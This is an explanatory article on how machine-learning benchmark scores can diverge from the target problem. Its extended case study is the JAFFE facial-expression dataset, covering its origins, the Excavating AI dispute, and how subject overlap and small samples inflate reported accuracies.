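# Benchmark datasets in machine learning, and how a high score can differ from solving the problem

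## What is a benchmark, and what is its score meant to tell us?

A benchmark dataset is a fixed collection of examples on which researchers score competing machine-learning methods, so that all the results are based on the same material. The word comes from land surveying. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a "bench mark" was a physical mark that surveyors used as a reference point for measuring elevations, and the term later came to mean any standard of comparison. Benchmarks now exist for handwriting, photographs, protein structures, weather and legal reasoning, and researchers usually treat a better score on a well-known one as evidence that a new method improves on the old ones.

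A benchmark score matters because the benchmark stands in for a real task, called the *target problem*. Hardly anybody cares about the examples themselves. A method can do very well on the examples but badly at the task, and researchers disagree about how large that gap usually is.

### A classifier and its test set

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into named classes. For example, a classifier might receive a photograph of a face and return one of seven names: happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear or neutral. JAFFE, a small set of posed photographs that became a standard test for such programs, uses the same seven names. Suppose a photographer makes a similar collection with rounder numbers by asking each of 100 people to make each expression three times, which gives 2,100 photographs. The photographer writes the name of the requested expression beside each photograph,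 and that name is the photograph's label.

In supervised learning, an algorithm learns what a frightened face looks like from labelled examples, not from hand-written rules. It adjusts the numerical parameters of a model until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Testing the model on the same 2,100 photographs it was trained on would show very little, because a model with enough parameters could store every picture with its label and score 100 per cent. The researcher therefore holds back some photographs, say the 420 of 20 people, as a test set and uses the remaining 1,680 as the training set. If the trained classifier's answers match the labels for 378 of the 420 test photographs, its accuracy is 378/420, or 90 per cent.

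That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the seven expressions were equally common, random guessing would score about 14 per cent, far below 90. But if half the faces were neutral, a program that always answered "neutral" would score 50 per cent.

Holding back a fifth of a small collection for testing wastes data, and the result depends on which people happen to be in the test set. K-fold cross-validation reduces both problems. The researcher divides the photographs into k equal parts, here five parts of 420, trains on four of them and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Each photograph is therefore tested once, by a model that wasn't trained on it, and the reported score is the average of the five accuracies. This requires five training runs, and because they produce five different models, the score describes the training procedure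 more than any single classifier. If the researcher divides the photographs at random, without regard to who is in them, pictures of the same person end up in both the training and test sets, and the test no longer measures how well the classifier works on people it hasn't seen.

### What turns a dataset into a benchmark

The 2,100 labelled photographs are not yet a benchmark. *Sionna Bench* (2026), a proposal for benchmarks in wireless communications, adopts a definition with three components: a motivating comparison, a measure of performance, and a sample of the task. A raw dataset provides only the sample. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list four components in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*: a learning problem, a standard split into training and evaluation data, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Leaderboards are common, but researchers can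 compare models without one. A workable definition of a benchmark is a dataset with a fixed task, a scoring rule and a test procedure, which researchers use to compare methods.

Changing any of these creates a different benchmark, even if the data stays the same. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) gives an example in which one benchmark could set a minimum accuracy and measure how fast the hardware runs, while another on the same dataset rewards only the best accuracy.

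The scoring rule can itself produce odd results. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled web photographs, became the basis of a challenge with 1,000 classes. A program could make five guesses per picture and succeeded if any of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would earn full marks on a picture labelled miniature schnauzer. A program that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would fail, even if the picture showed a dog sitting in a street and every guess was reasonable.

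### Three inferences from one number

A score of 90 per cent on 420 photographs measures only how a model did on those photographs. To conclude more, a reader has to infer from these test examples to others of the same kind, from that kind of data to the data met in use, and from the recorded label to what the reader cares about. People often make all three inferences at once.

Statistics has a good account of the inference to other examples of the same kind. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_i$ for a photograph and $y_i$ for its label, and let $\ell$ equal 0 when the prediction matches the label and 1 when it does not. The error on a test set of $n$ examples is

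$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

which here is 0.10, or one minus the accuracy. The quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average over the whole population that the photographs came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow a researcher to treat the measured error as an estimate of the expected one. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions can suffice, sometimes at the cost of a wider margin of error.

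If the conditions held for the face classifier, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1/420}$, or about 1.5 percentage points, and the true accuracy would probably lie between 87 and 93 per cent. With only 42 test photographs, the range would be about 81 to 99 per cent. Even the range of 87 to 93 is too narrow, because the 420 photographs show only 20 people, and 21 photographs of the same person are not independent draws.

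Now suppose that an archivist finds a box of portraits by the same photographer, of the same sort of people in the same studio, but without the notes, and wants to know which expression the photographer requested in each. Suppose also that some test pictures had near-copies in the training set, taken half a second apart. The classifier scores 90 per cent on the test set and 70 per cent on the box. The box contains exactly the kind of data in the benchmark, and the recorded label is exactly what the archivist wants, so the inference that failed is the one from the test pictures to new examples. The near-copies had raised the test score above the classifier's real accuracy on that kind of data.

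Even with the near-copies removed and a valid score of 90 per cent, the model can do worse on a different box of portraits. Suppose these come from a street photographer who asked for the same seven expressions, but the sitters are older and the light falls from one side. Accuracy drops to 60 per cent. The model would still score 90 per cent on new pictures from the original studio, and the archivist still wants the requested expression, so only the inference from the score to the data met in use fails. Researchers call the cause distribution shift. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a closely related step, which they call extrapolation, as an inference from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks. That claim is narrower than one about use, but researchers can check it.

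Suppose a psychologist returns to the original studio, photographs new but similar volunteers under the same instructions, and wants to know which of them felt afraid. The classifier correctly names the requested expression in nine out of ten of these photographs. It may still be nearly useless to the psychologist, since a person who makes a frightened face on request need not be frightened. More photographs or a better model would not help, because the labels record which expression each person was asked to make, and the psychologist wants to know what they felt. Designers of psychological tests would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of some abstract quality.

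Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the test theorist Michael Kane, compare the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. One failed step can invalidate the conclusion, however sound the others are. A very large test set therefore does not make up for labels that record the wrong thing. This is easy to overlook because only the statistical step comes with formulas and error bars.

Nobody can test a system on every input it will meet, so a benchmark serves as a measurable proxy for the quantity that matters. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind offers a shorter checklist in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that a strong score indicates wider ability only if the model has not trained on the benchmark data and has learned the concepts that the benchmark's designers intended. Both conditions concern the model, so the choice of label must be justified separately.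 A classifier that had learned the intended concept of a posed frightened face could meet both conditions and still be no use to the psychologist.

Low scores need the same careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds from a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that we would have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too few families in the sample or causes that the survey never recorded, before concluding that nobody can predict how lives turn out.

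### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

All of these failures can happen without anybody trying to raise the score. Trying to raise it creates another problem, which social scientists described well before machine learning relied on leaderboards.

Goodhart's law says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The economist Charles Goodhart presented it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, in a paper that he later reprinted as a book chapter, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He was writing about central banks, which wanted to control inflation and had each targeted the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. Goodhart's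 retrospective, *Goodhart's law*, which a central-banking blog posted in 2018, calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The law is therefore a rule of thumb, and showing that a particular benchmark has failed takes separate evidence.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from studying social programmes. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt" the very activities that it was supposed to track. He admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. He described an experiment in Texarkana in which contractors taught disadvantaged pupils and were paid according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions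 on the final test, and defended this by arguing that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell still thought that achievement tests could be good indicators where teachers aimed at general competence.

The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. It is catchier than Goodhart's sentence but omits that there was a real regularity to begin with. Steele (1999) insists on this point in *What is Goodhart’s Law?* and illustrates it with wedding rings. Ring sales might well predict births a year or so later. But if a government restricted sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. The correlation was real, but it depended on nobody trying to use it to control births.

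Many complaints about benchmarks confuse this with a simpler fault. The requested expression was a doubtful proxy for felt emotion before anyone had trained a classifier. Accuracy on the 420 test photographs may start out as a good proxy for accuracy on new photographs from the same studio, then become a worse one as hundreds of teams try variations and keep whichever score best on those 420. A new test set fixes that decline, but fixing the first fault requires different labels. The two faults can also combine, since a proxy that separates bad methods from decent ones may stop being informative once every competitor scores near the top.

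### How to find out that a score and its target have come apart

The most direct evidence comes from a new test set made by the same photographer under the same instructions. If accuracy falls on the new set, and nothing about the sitters or the studio has changed, the original score overstated performance even on studio pictures. If accuracy holds on the new studio pictures but falls on pictures from other cameras, places or age groups, the problem is that the classifier's performance doesn't carry over to the pictures it is used on. Researchers can also alter the test pictures, for example by masking every face. A classifier that still scores well on the masked pictures is relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in this dataset but has nothing to do with expressions.

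None of those experiments tests whether the labels are correct. To check that, researchers need a second measurement of the target from outside the benchmark, such as the sitters' own reports of what they felt, and a count of how often the labels agree with it. Applying the outside measurement to both old and new methods can also help to show whether optimising for the benchmark caused the gap between benchmark scores and performance on the target. If the gap was just as wide for the earliest methods, the benchmark was probably a poor proxy from the start. If the gap opened as scores rose, competition for higher scores is the more likely cause, although the population or the conditions of use may have changed over the same period.

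A benchmark may overstate the accuracy of every method and still rank them correctly. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find much stronger evidence for the order of the models than for their absolute scores. The order is enough for a researcher choosing between two classifiers, but the archivist needs the absolute score to estimate how many of the portraits will end up with the wrong name.

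## Why was JAFFE made, and how did it become a benchmark?

Michael Lyons, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba assembled the JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression) dataset in 1996 for an experiment on how people see faces. Lyons worked at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, and Kamachi and Gyoba were psychologists at Kyushu University. Their experiment used no classifier, and their analysis ignored the names of the expressions they had asked the women to pose. Since 1998, predicting those names has been the usual task for classifiers tested on JAFFE.

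### Making the photographs

Kamachi recruited ten women in the university's psychology department. Each faced a camera through a semi-reflective plastic sheet and released the shutter by remote control while watching her reflection in the sheet. Lyons (2021) calls the pictures selfies in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*. The women tied back their hair, tungsten lamps lit their faces evenly, and a box around the space between camera and sheet kept out stray reflections, according to *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets (IVC Special Issue)* (Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba, 2020), an extended version of a 1998 conference paper. The team printed the pictures in black and white and scanned them.

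The instructions were much looser. Each volunteer received Japanese words for happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and an expressionless face, and took three or four pictures for each. Nobody told her which muscles to move or gave her a model to copy. The psychologist Paul Ekman had built an older set, *Pictures of Facial Affect*, by repeatedly selecting the most typical examples, but Lyons and colleagues kept nearly every photograph. They had 219 in all and later released 213, leaving out six by oversight. With so little direction or selection, two smiles by the same woman can look quite different, and two women's frightened faces may have little in common.

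Limiting both posers and raters to Japanese women kept the experiment simple, but the ratings reflected only how that group saw the faces. In a later study with American and Japanese participants, 82 per cent of the Japanese saw one of the anger poses as anger, compared with 34 per cent of the Americans. Fear was difficult even for Japanese observers, as Gyoba had predicted from earlier research. In the JAFFE ratings, "fear" received the highest average score on only a quarter of the fear photographs, and surprise and disgust each scored highest slightly more often.

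### What the experiment tested

The team wanted to know whether a simple mathematical model of early vision would find the same faces alike as human observers do. The model was built from Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges. Centred on a point in a photograph, it responds strongly if the image there has lines or edges of about the same width and direction. Cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, respond in roughly this way. Write $\mathbf u$ for the position relative to the filter's centre, $\mathbf k$ for a vector that sets the spacing and direction of the stripes, and $s$ for the distance over which they fade. The formula is then

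$$g(\mathbf u)=\frac{1}{s^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\mathbf u|^2}{2s^2}\right)\left[\cos(\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf u)-\exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2|\mathbf k|^2}{2}\right)\right].$$

The cosine produces the stripes, and the exponential in front makes them fade. Subtracting the constant keeps the response the same when the whole picture is brightened by a uniform amount. A second filter uses a sine instead of the cosine. The square root of the sum of the two squared responses gives one amplitude, which hardly changes if the filter is misplaced by about a pixel.

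Lyons and colleagues used stripes that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels, each in six directions, which gives 18 amplitudes at every point. They placed a grid of 34 points on each face by hand. Writing $\mathbf R_p$ for the list of 18 amplitudes at point $p$, the similarity of photographs $A$ and $B$ is

$$S(A,B)=\frac{1}{34}\sum_{p=1}^{34}\frac{\mathbf R_p^{A}\cdot\mathbf R_p^{B}}{\|\mathbf R_p^{A}\|\,\|\mathbf R_p^{B}\|}.$$

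Two identical photographs score 1, and the score falls as the patterns of lines around the 34 points diverge.

Female students rated how strongly each face showed each of the six emotions on a five-point scale. One smiling picture averaged 4.87 for happiness and less than 1.4 for each of the other five. These semantic ratings gave each photograph a list of six numbers, and the distance between two lists measured how differently the students saw the two faces.

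Finally, the team checked whether the Gabor model and the students ranked pairs of photographs by similarity in the same order. For example, if the model scores two of a woman's smiles as more alike than one of the smiles and a scowl, the students agree if their ratings also place the two smiles closer together. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The team calculated it separately for each woman. As a control, they repeated the comparison with a geometric model, which used only the distances of the other 33 points from the tip of the nose.

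The correlation with the students' ratings averaged 0.568 for the Gabor model and 0.366 for the geometric one. When the team left out the fear photographs and the word "fear", the averages rose to 0.679 and 0.462. Different students supplied the second set of ratings, so removing the difficult pictures may not explain the whole rise. All four averages exclude one woman, NM, whose expressions the team found hard to interpret. Including her in the first comparison gives 0.548 and 0.339, which leaves the gap almost unchanged. Lyons and colleagues write that the Gabor model did better in every case, but in their table the geometric model scored slightly higher for one woman, KL (0.472 against 0.465).

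The team attributes the gap to skin texture, which an expression changes along with the position of the features. A furrowed brow adds lines that a Gabor filter detects but a set of distances doesn't capture. The result, which the team got without fitting any parameters to the ratings, supports the claim that the model captures part of what people respond to in a face. It is harder to judge how large a part, because the paper doesn't report how well one group of students' ratings would have predicted another's.

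The experiment was also meant to compare two theories of emotion, one that treats emotions as separate categories and one that treats them as positions on a few continuous scales. Lyons and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. Two dimensions were enough to map both the model's similarities and the students'. In both maps, one direction ran roughly from anger and disgust to happiness, and the other from sadness to surprise. Psychologists who favour continuous scales had long described emotions by much the same two dimensions, pleasantness and arousal.

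None of this required the pose labels. The team deliberately avoided them because a posed face is seldom a pure example of one expression, and comparing similarities doesn't require pure examples. Even so, they had classifiers in mind as a possible application. *Coding facial expressions with Gabor wavelets*, the 1998 conference paper, already stated in its abstract that the results showed such a classifier to be possible.

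### Sixty raters or ninety-two?

Published descriptions of JAFFE disagree about how many people rated the faces. Lyons and colleagues report 92 students in four groups. Two groups of 31 rated all six emotions, one on 108 photographs and the other on the remaining 111. Two groups of 15 did a version of the task that left out fear. Lyons's 2021 account gives 60 observers, as does an undated web page by the makers, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Database*. A differently worded page, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset*, gives 62.

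The 62 people are those in the two groups that rated fear, and 60 appears to be the same figure rounded. The other 30 belong to the separate experiment. *Comparison Between Geometry-Based and Gabor-Wavelets-Based Facial Expression Recognition Using Multi-Layer Perceptron* (Zhang, Lyons and colleagues, 1998) also reports 60 people in one experiment and 30 in the other. But the two fear-rating groups saw different photographs, so each picture's ratings on all six words are averages over only 31 students. The undated page says that 60 people rated each image, nearly double the real number.

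### From ratings to labels

The paper by Zhang and colleagues was also the first to train a classifier on JAFFE. Zhengyou Zhang, a computer-vision researcher who visited ATR in 1997, heard Lyons talk about the experiment and suggested adding a neural network to the model to sort the photographs into the seven expressions.

The network received the 68 coordinates of the 34 points, the 612 Gabor amplitudes measured at them, or both. It compressed these through a middle layer of 1 to 20 units and returned a probability for each of the seven expressions. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the pose labels and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the 213 photographs at random. For each held-out part, they trained ten networks from different random starting points, and they averaged the results of all 100. With seven units in the middle layer, the system agreed with the pose label on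 90.1 per cent of the test photographs. Without the fear pictures, Gabor amplitudes alone reached 92.2 per cent and coordinates alone 73.3. Gabor amplitudes had also done better than coordinates in the perception experiment.

The network's correct answers, however, were defined differently from those in the perception experiment. There, the model had to match the students' ratings, so if the students saw surprise in a picture posed as fear, surprise was part of the correct description. For the network, the correct answer was fear, because that was what the woman had been trying to show. Zhang and colleagues knew that the posed expression could differ from the one people saw, and remarked that many of the network's wrong answers looked reasonable, since the woman might have posed the expression badly. They used the ratings only to compare the network with human observers, in a way that Lyons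 later called misleading.

With that paper, JAFFE acquired the other parts of a benchmark: a task (name the requested expression), a score (the share of correct names) and a procedure for testing. In 1999 Lyons, Julien Budynek and Shigeru Akamatsu published a second classifier for the same pictures. They fed the Gabor amplitudes into linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted sums of the inputs that best separate the classes. It performed about as well as the neural network.

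The makers also gave the photographs and ratings to other researchers, free for non-commercial scientific work. Lyons describes this as a matter of open data and was surprised by what followed. By 2007 so many groups had used JAFFE to compare classifiers that Lyons publicly questioned the point of doing so, but the practice continued. *A Spiking Neural Network Based Cortex-Like Mechanism*, from 2012, includes a table comparing its method's accuracy on JAFFE with the published results of other methods. *Facial expression recognition using three-stage support vector machines*, from 2019, lists JAFFE as one of three "commonly adopted" datasets, and *A feature boosted deep learning method for automatic facial expression recognition*, from 2023, calls it a standard, widely used dataset. In May 2026 Videla and Mukamalla, in *Explainable gradient convolutional vector fuzzy pattern analysis based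 on ensemble model*, reported 97 per cent accuracy on the same 213 photographs.

### Why it suited classifier research

Videla and Mukamalla attribute JAFFE's appeal to its manageable size and clear labels. Easy access must have helped too. The whole set is a 12-megabyte download, and for more than twenty years its makers asked users only to read and accept the conditions. Two other well-known face collections, FERET and Cohn-Kanade, required a signed application.

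The pictures also lack much of what makes ordinary photographs hard to classify. In *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) list difficulties including turned heads, hands or glasses in front of the face, uneven light and blur. Lyons and colleagues had removed nearly all of these because their experiment needed comparable faces. The classes are almost equal in size, from 29 pictures of disgust to 32 of fear, so a program can't score well by always giving the most common answer. Georgiou and colleagues point out that neutral and happy faces predominate in most public collections.

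A dataset's size mattered less in 1998 than it would later. Programs then used measurements that researchers had designed by hand, such as Gabor amplitudes, and needed only a fairly simple classifier, which a couple of hundred photographs could be enough to train. Deep networks learn their own measurements from the pixels and usually need far more pictures. This may be why recent papers tend to test on JAFFE alongside larger sets. The 2023 paper, for example, adds a collection with 28,709 training images.

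Annotators often disagree when they name the expression in a found photograph, and somebody has to settle the disagreement. JAFFE didn't need this step because the team labelled each picture with the expression it had asked the volunteer to pose. Videla and Mukamalla call this "unambiguous ground truth". The labels are unambiguous as a record of what the team requested, but according to the README file distributed with the pictures, no face in the set shows a single emotion, and all are "admixtures of different emotions". The ratings that show these mixtures are in the same file, but a researcher who only wants an accuracy figure can ignore them because each photograph's file name already contains the pose label.

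### The dispute over *Excavating AI*

In September 2019 the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen opened *Training Humans*, an exhibition at the Fondazione Prada in Milan of pictures used to train computer-vision systems, including more than a hundred JAFFE photographs. In their accompanying essay, *Excavating AI*, they argued that every layer of a training set is political: the overall scheme of classification, the individual classes and the labelled pictures. They used JAFFE to illustrate all three. They wrote that its intended purpose was to help machine-learning systems recognise emotions in new images. They also attributed several implicit assertions to it, including that there are six emotions plus a neutral state and that a person's face has a fixed relationship to what she truly feels.

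Lyons answered twice, first in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) and at greater length in 2021. Lyons helped make the set and is hardly neutral, but the documents support Lyons's account of its purpose. In the experiment, the team trained no model and reported no recognition rates, and the design makes sense only as a study of perception. Crawford and Paglen also said JAFFE was small because it predated social media and the mass copying of pictures from the web. Lyons replied that web photographs, with their uncontrolled light and camera angles, would have been useless for the experiment, and that if the team had wanted to train a classifier, it would have photographed more people, and more varied ones.

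Lyons's case about what the labels mean is good but less clear-cut. The makers never claimed that there are only six emotions or that the volunteers felt what they posed, but their language was sometimes loose. The extended paper describes a pose label as "the emotion posed" and says that observers rated the "emotional content" of pictures. Lyons objects to calling the volunteers "models", yet the undated web page also uses that word. Lyons had also co-written a paper that used the set to train a classifier within two years of photographing it.

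The assumptions Crawford and Paglen listed fit some of JAFFE's users much better than its makers. Videla and Mukamalla describe the ten women as displaying "the seven prototypical emotions" and present their method as a way to identify human emotions. Lyons concedes that people who use the set without reading its documentation might take the labels that way. The essay's argument would have been stronger if it had criticised what later researchers did with the photographs.

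Most of the essay isn't about JAFFE, and the mistake doesn't undermine its general argument. Its main example is ImageNet, whose builders paid online workers to sort millions of pictures. ImageNet's "person" branch had 2,833 subcategories, and strangers' photographs appeared under headings such as "loser" and "kleptomaniac". Another collection, UTKFace, assigns each of more than 20,000 faces to one of five races. Crawford and Paglen argue that whoever chooses the categories decides what a system can find in a picture, and that deleting the insults or balancing the numbers doesn't change that. "Political" may be a strong word for a folder of apples, but somebody did decide that the correct answer for a JAFFE photograph is the word given to the volunteer rather than the word most observers would choose. That decision can determine whether an answer is scored as right or wrong.

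Lyons's most serious complaint was about consent. The volunteers had agreed to scientific use of their photographs, and the terms of use allowed only non-commercial research. The exhibition showed their faces to a paying public, and visitors' pictures of the display spread across social media. One photograph of a recognisable volunteer went on sale at Getty Images, and it took Lyons several days to have it removed. The Fondazione Prada maintained that the exhibition was non-commercial scientific research. Crawford said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could ask to have their pictures removed. Lyons replied that consent has to come before the use. That objection is hard to answer, particularly since *Excavating AI* itself criticises ImageNet for taking people's photographs without their knowledge. Crawford and Paglen have a good reason for keeping disputed datasets available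 for study, since nobody can trace a system's faults once its training pictures have disappeared, but researchers can study a dataset without exhibiting the faces in it.

*AI & Society* published a version of Crawford and Paglen's essay *Excavating AI* on 8 June 2021. Lyons wrote that summer that the journal had retracted it from its website. If so, the retraction was temporary, because the journal now carries a corrected version. The journal announced in *Correction to: Excavating AI*, dated 23 November 2021, that its editor-in-chief had removed one figure over copyright and consent, and had also removed the sentence on JAFFE's intended purpose. The notice lists no change to the passage on implicit assertions, and the web version of the essay still includes the deleted sentence. The official repository for the photographs, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset* (1997), now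 forbids showing them in museums and galleries and requires users to cite Lyons's 2021 reply.

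## What does 95 per cent accuracy on JAFFE show?

An accuracy of 95 per cent on JAFFE means that a program correctly named the expression the woman had been asked to make in about 202 of the 213 photographs. Papers have reported accuracies above 90 per cent since 1998, but researchers often test a program on women whose other pictures are in its training set. One method's accuracy fell from 96.3 per cent to 63.2 per cent when those other pictures were left out of the training set.

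### Familiar women and new ones

*Local Higher-Order Statistics (LHS)* (Sharma and Jurie, 2015) obtained both figures with a program that describes a face by its fine texture. For every pixel, the program records how much lighter or darker each of the eight neighbouring pixels is. It then summarises the patterns of differences in each block of 10 by 10 pixels. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, learns from these summaries to distinguish the seven expressions.

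Sharma and Jurie got 96.3 per cent when they tested on one picture of each expression by each woman, 70 in all, and trained on the rest. They got 63.2 per cent when they tested on every picture of one woman, trained on the other nine women, and repeated this for each of the ten. Testing only on people absent from the training pictures is called subject-independent evaluation, and doing so one person at a time is called leave-one-subject-out cross-validation. Scores for two older ways of describing texture fell about as much, from 94.3 to 61.8 per cent for local binary patterns and from 95.1 to 60.6 per cent for local ternary patterns. Even the lower scores are far above the 14 per cent that guessing would give, so the programs had learned something that applies to new women.

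A simple model of a face picture helps to explain the drop. Rim, Honari and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Facial Analysis and Performance Driven Animation through Disentangling Identity and Expression*, treat the pixel values of picture $j$ of person $i$ as a sum of four parts:

$$x_{ij}=m+a_i+b_{ij}+e_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the average face, $a_i$ is whatever stays the same in all of that person's pictures, $b_{ij}$ is the effect of the expression, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. If we subtract one picture of a woman from another picture of her, $m$ and $a_i$ cancel, leaving only the differences in expression and noise. If we instead subtract a picture of another woman, $h$, the difference between the two women's faces, $a_i-a_h$, also remains, and it can be larger than the difference between a smile and a scowl.

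A classifier that has trained on a woman's other pictures can therefore do well by finding the one most like the new picture. It may have learned how each of these ten women smiles without learning much that would help with an eleventh. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't prevent this. Suppose a woman took three pictures of surprise and one is in the test set. If the researcher divided the 213 photographs into ten parts at random, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set.

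Zhang and colleagues divided the pictures in that way in 1998, when their neural network reached 90.1 per cent. Lyons, a co-author, objected that the same women appeared in both the training and test pictures. A follow-up study found that a simple statistical classifier could match or slightly beat the network, but that the classifier was significantly less accurate on new women. So the problem was known almost from the time JAFFE was first used as a benchmark.

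Rim and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of familiar faces. Their algorithm uses the women's identities to separate $a_i$ from $b_{ij}$, then classifies each picture from its expression part alone. It reached 72.17 per cent on women left out of training. But they chose two of the classifier's settings using one picture of each expression from the left-out woman, so she wasn't entirely new to the system. They also quote 55.24 per cent from Cheng and colleagues, who tested a different classifier on left-out women and prepared the pictures differently.

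The higher figure is still a valid measure of accuracy on familiar faces, which matters to somebody building a program for a single user who is willing to pose for a few labelled pictures first. Most proposed uses of expression classifiers involve strangers, though, and for those the relevant figures are closer to 63 per cent than to 96.

### Two photographs, ten women

Small test sets also make small differences between methods hard to interpret. With 70 test pictures, as in Sharma and Jurie's test on familiar women, each picture accounts for 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. If method A gets 67 right and method B gets 65, their accuracies are 95.7 and 92.9 per cent. This difference of two pictures could look like a clear improvement in a results table.

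To judge whether A is better, we need only the pictures that one method got right and the other got wrong. In the case most favourable to A, there are two such pictures and A is right about both. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and A would win both a quarter of the time. The same totals could arise if A won five disagreements and lost three. If the methods were equally good, A would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time. Neither case is much evidence that A is better.

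Cross-validation lets researchers test on all 213 pictures. If these were independent draws, the standard error of a 95 per cent score would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{213}}\approx 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points, and the true accuracy would probably lie between 92 and 98 per cent. But the pictures show only ten women, and a program that has trouble with one woman's face will probably make mistakes on many of her 21 or so pictures.

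Sharma and Jurie's results show how much this matters. In their test on new women, accuracy varied from woman to woman with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. They explain that some of the women's expressions look much alike, while other women's differ a great deal. Taking the women as the units of the sample, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{16.5}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 5.2$$

percentage points. The formula for independent pictures would have given 3.3 at this level of accuracy. For the purpose of estimating accuracy on new women, the 213 photographs are worth only about 85 independent ones.

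With so few women, the usual 95 per cent range around 63.2 runs from about 51 to 75. Even this range is somewhat too narrow, because the ten tests share most of their training pictures, so their results aren't fully independent, and the women all came from one university department. Rim and colleagues' 72.17 per cent is nine points higher than Sharma and Jurie's result, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

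The score on familiar women looks far more precise, at 96.3 plus or minus 1.5, but the paper's error bars can mislead. The 1.5 is the variation between ten runs with different test pictures of the same ten women. It doesn't include the variation from photographing ten other women, which is the main source of uncertainty for anyone who wants to use the program on strangers.

Sharma and Jurie conclude that their method recognises expressions better than the two older ones. On women not in the training data, its average accuracy was 1.4 points higher than that of local binary patterns and 2.6 points higher than that of local ternary patterns, but each method's accuracy varied between women by 16 to 24 points. The averages alone are therefore weak evidence that the method is better. Comparing the methods woman by woman might show a consistent advantage, since a face that is hard for one method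 is probably hard for the others.

### Why the published scores are hard to compare

The accuracies in different papers often come from different pictures and different tests. Happy and Routray (2015), in *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition Using Features of Salient Facial Patches*, report 91.8 per cent, or 168 correct out of 183. They left out the 30 neutral photographs, so their program chose among six expressions. They used ten-fold cross-validation and don't mention keeping the women in the training pictures out of the test pictures. They say they couldn't easily compare their method with others because they lacked information about the data and test procedures in earlier work.

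Leaving out the neutral faces means the program can no longer mistake a faint expression for a neutral face. It also raises the score for guessing from 14 to 17 per cent, but that hardly matters for a program that scores above 90. Cha and Kwon (2026), in *Facial Emotion Recognition via Fusion of Deep and Handcrafted Features*, also removed the neutral class. They argue that a face with little movement gives little information to their method, which measures both angles between points on the face and edges around the nose and mouth. Removing the class is a reasonable way to study those measurements, but the method might do badly on neutral faces.

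Videla and Mukamalla report 97 per cent accuracy and kept all seven classes, but they do not describe dividing the JAFFE pictures into training and test sets. They also report 93 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network, the usual kind of deep network for images. Two months later, Cha and Kwon tested several such networks on JAFFE, and the best was 74 per cent accurate before they added their own measurements.

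| Work | Expressions | Test pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (1998) | 7 | Random tenths of the set, familiar women | 90.1 |
| Sharma and Jurie | 7 | One per expression, familiar women | 96.3 |
| Sharma and Jurie | 7 | All pictures of a new woman | 63.2 |
| Rim and colleagues | 7 | New woman, but some of her pictures used for tuning | 72.2 |
| Happy and Routray | 6 | Tenths of the set, no mention of separating the women | 91.8 |
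| Cha and Kwon, best result | 6 | Fifths of the set, familiar women | 76.2 |
| Cha and Kwon, best result | 6 | All pictures of a new woman | 81.0 |
| Videla and Mukamalla | 7 | Not described | 97 |

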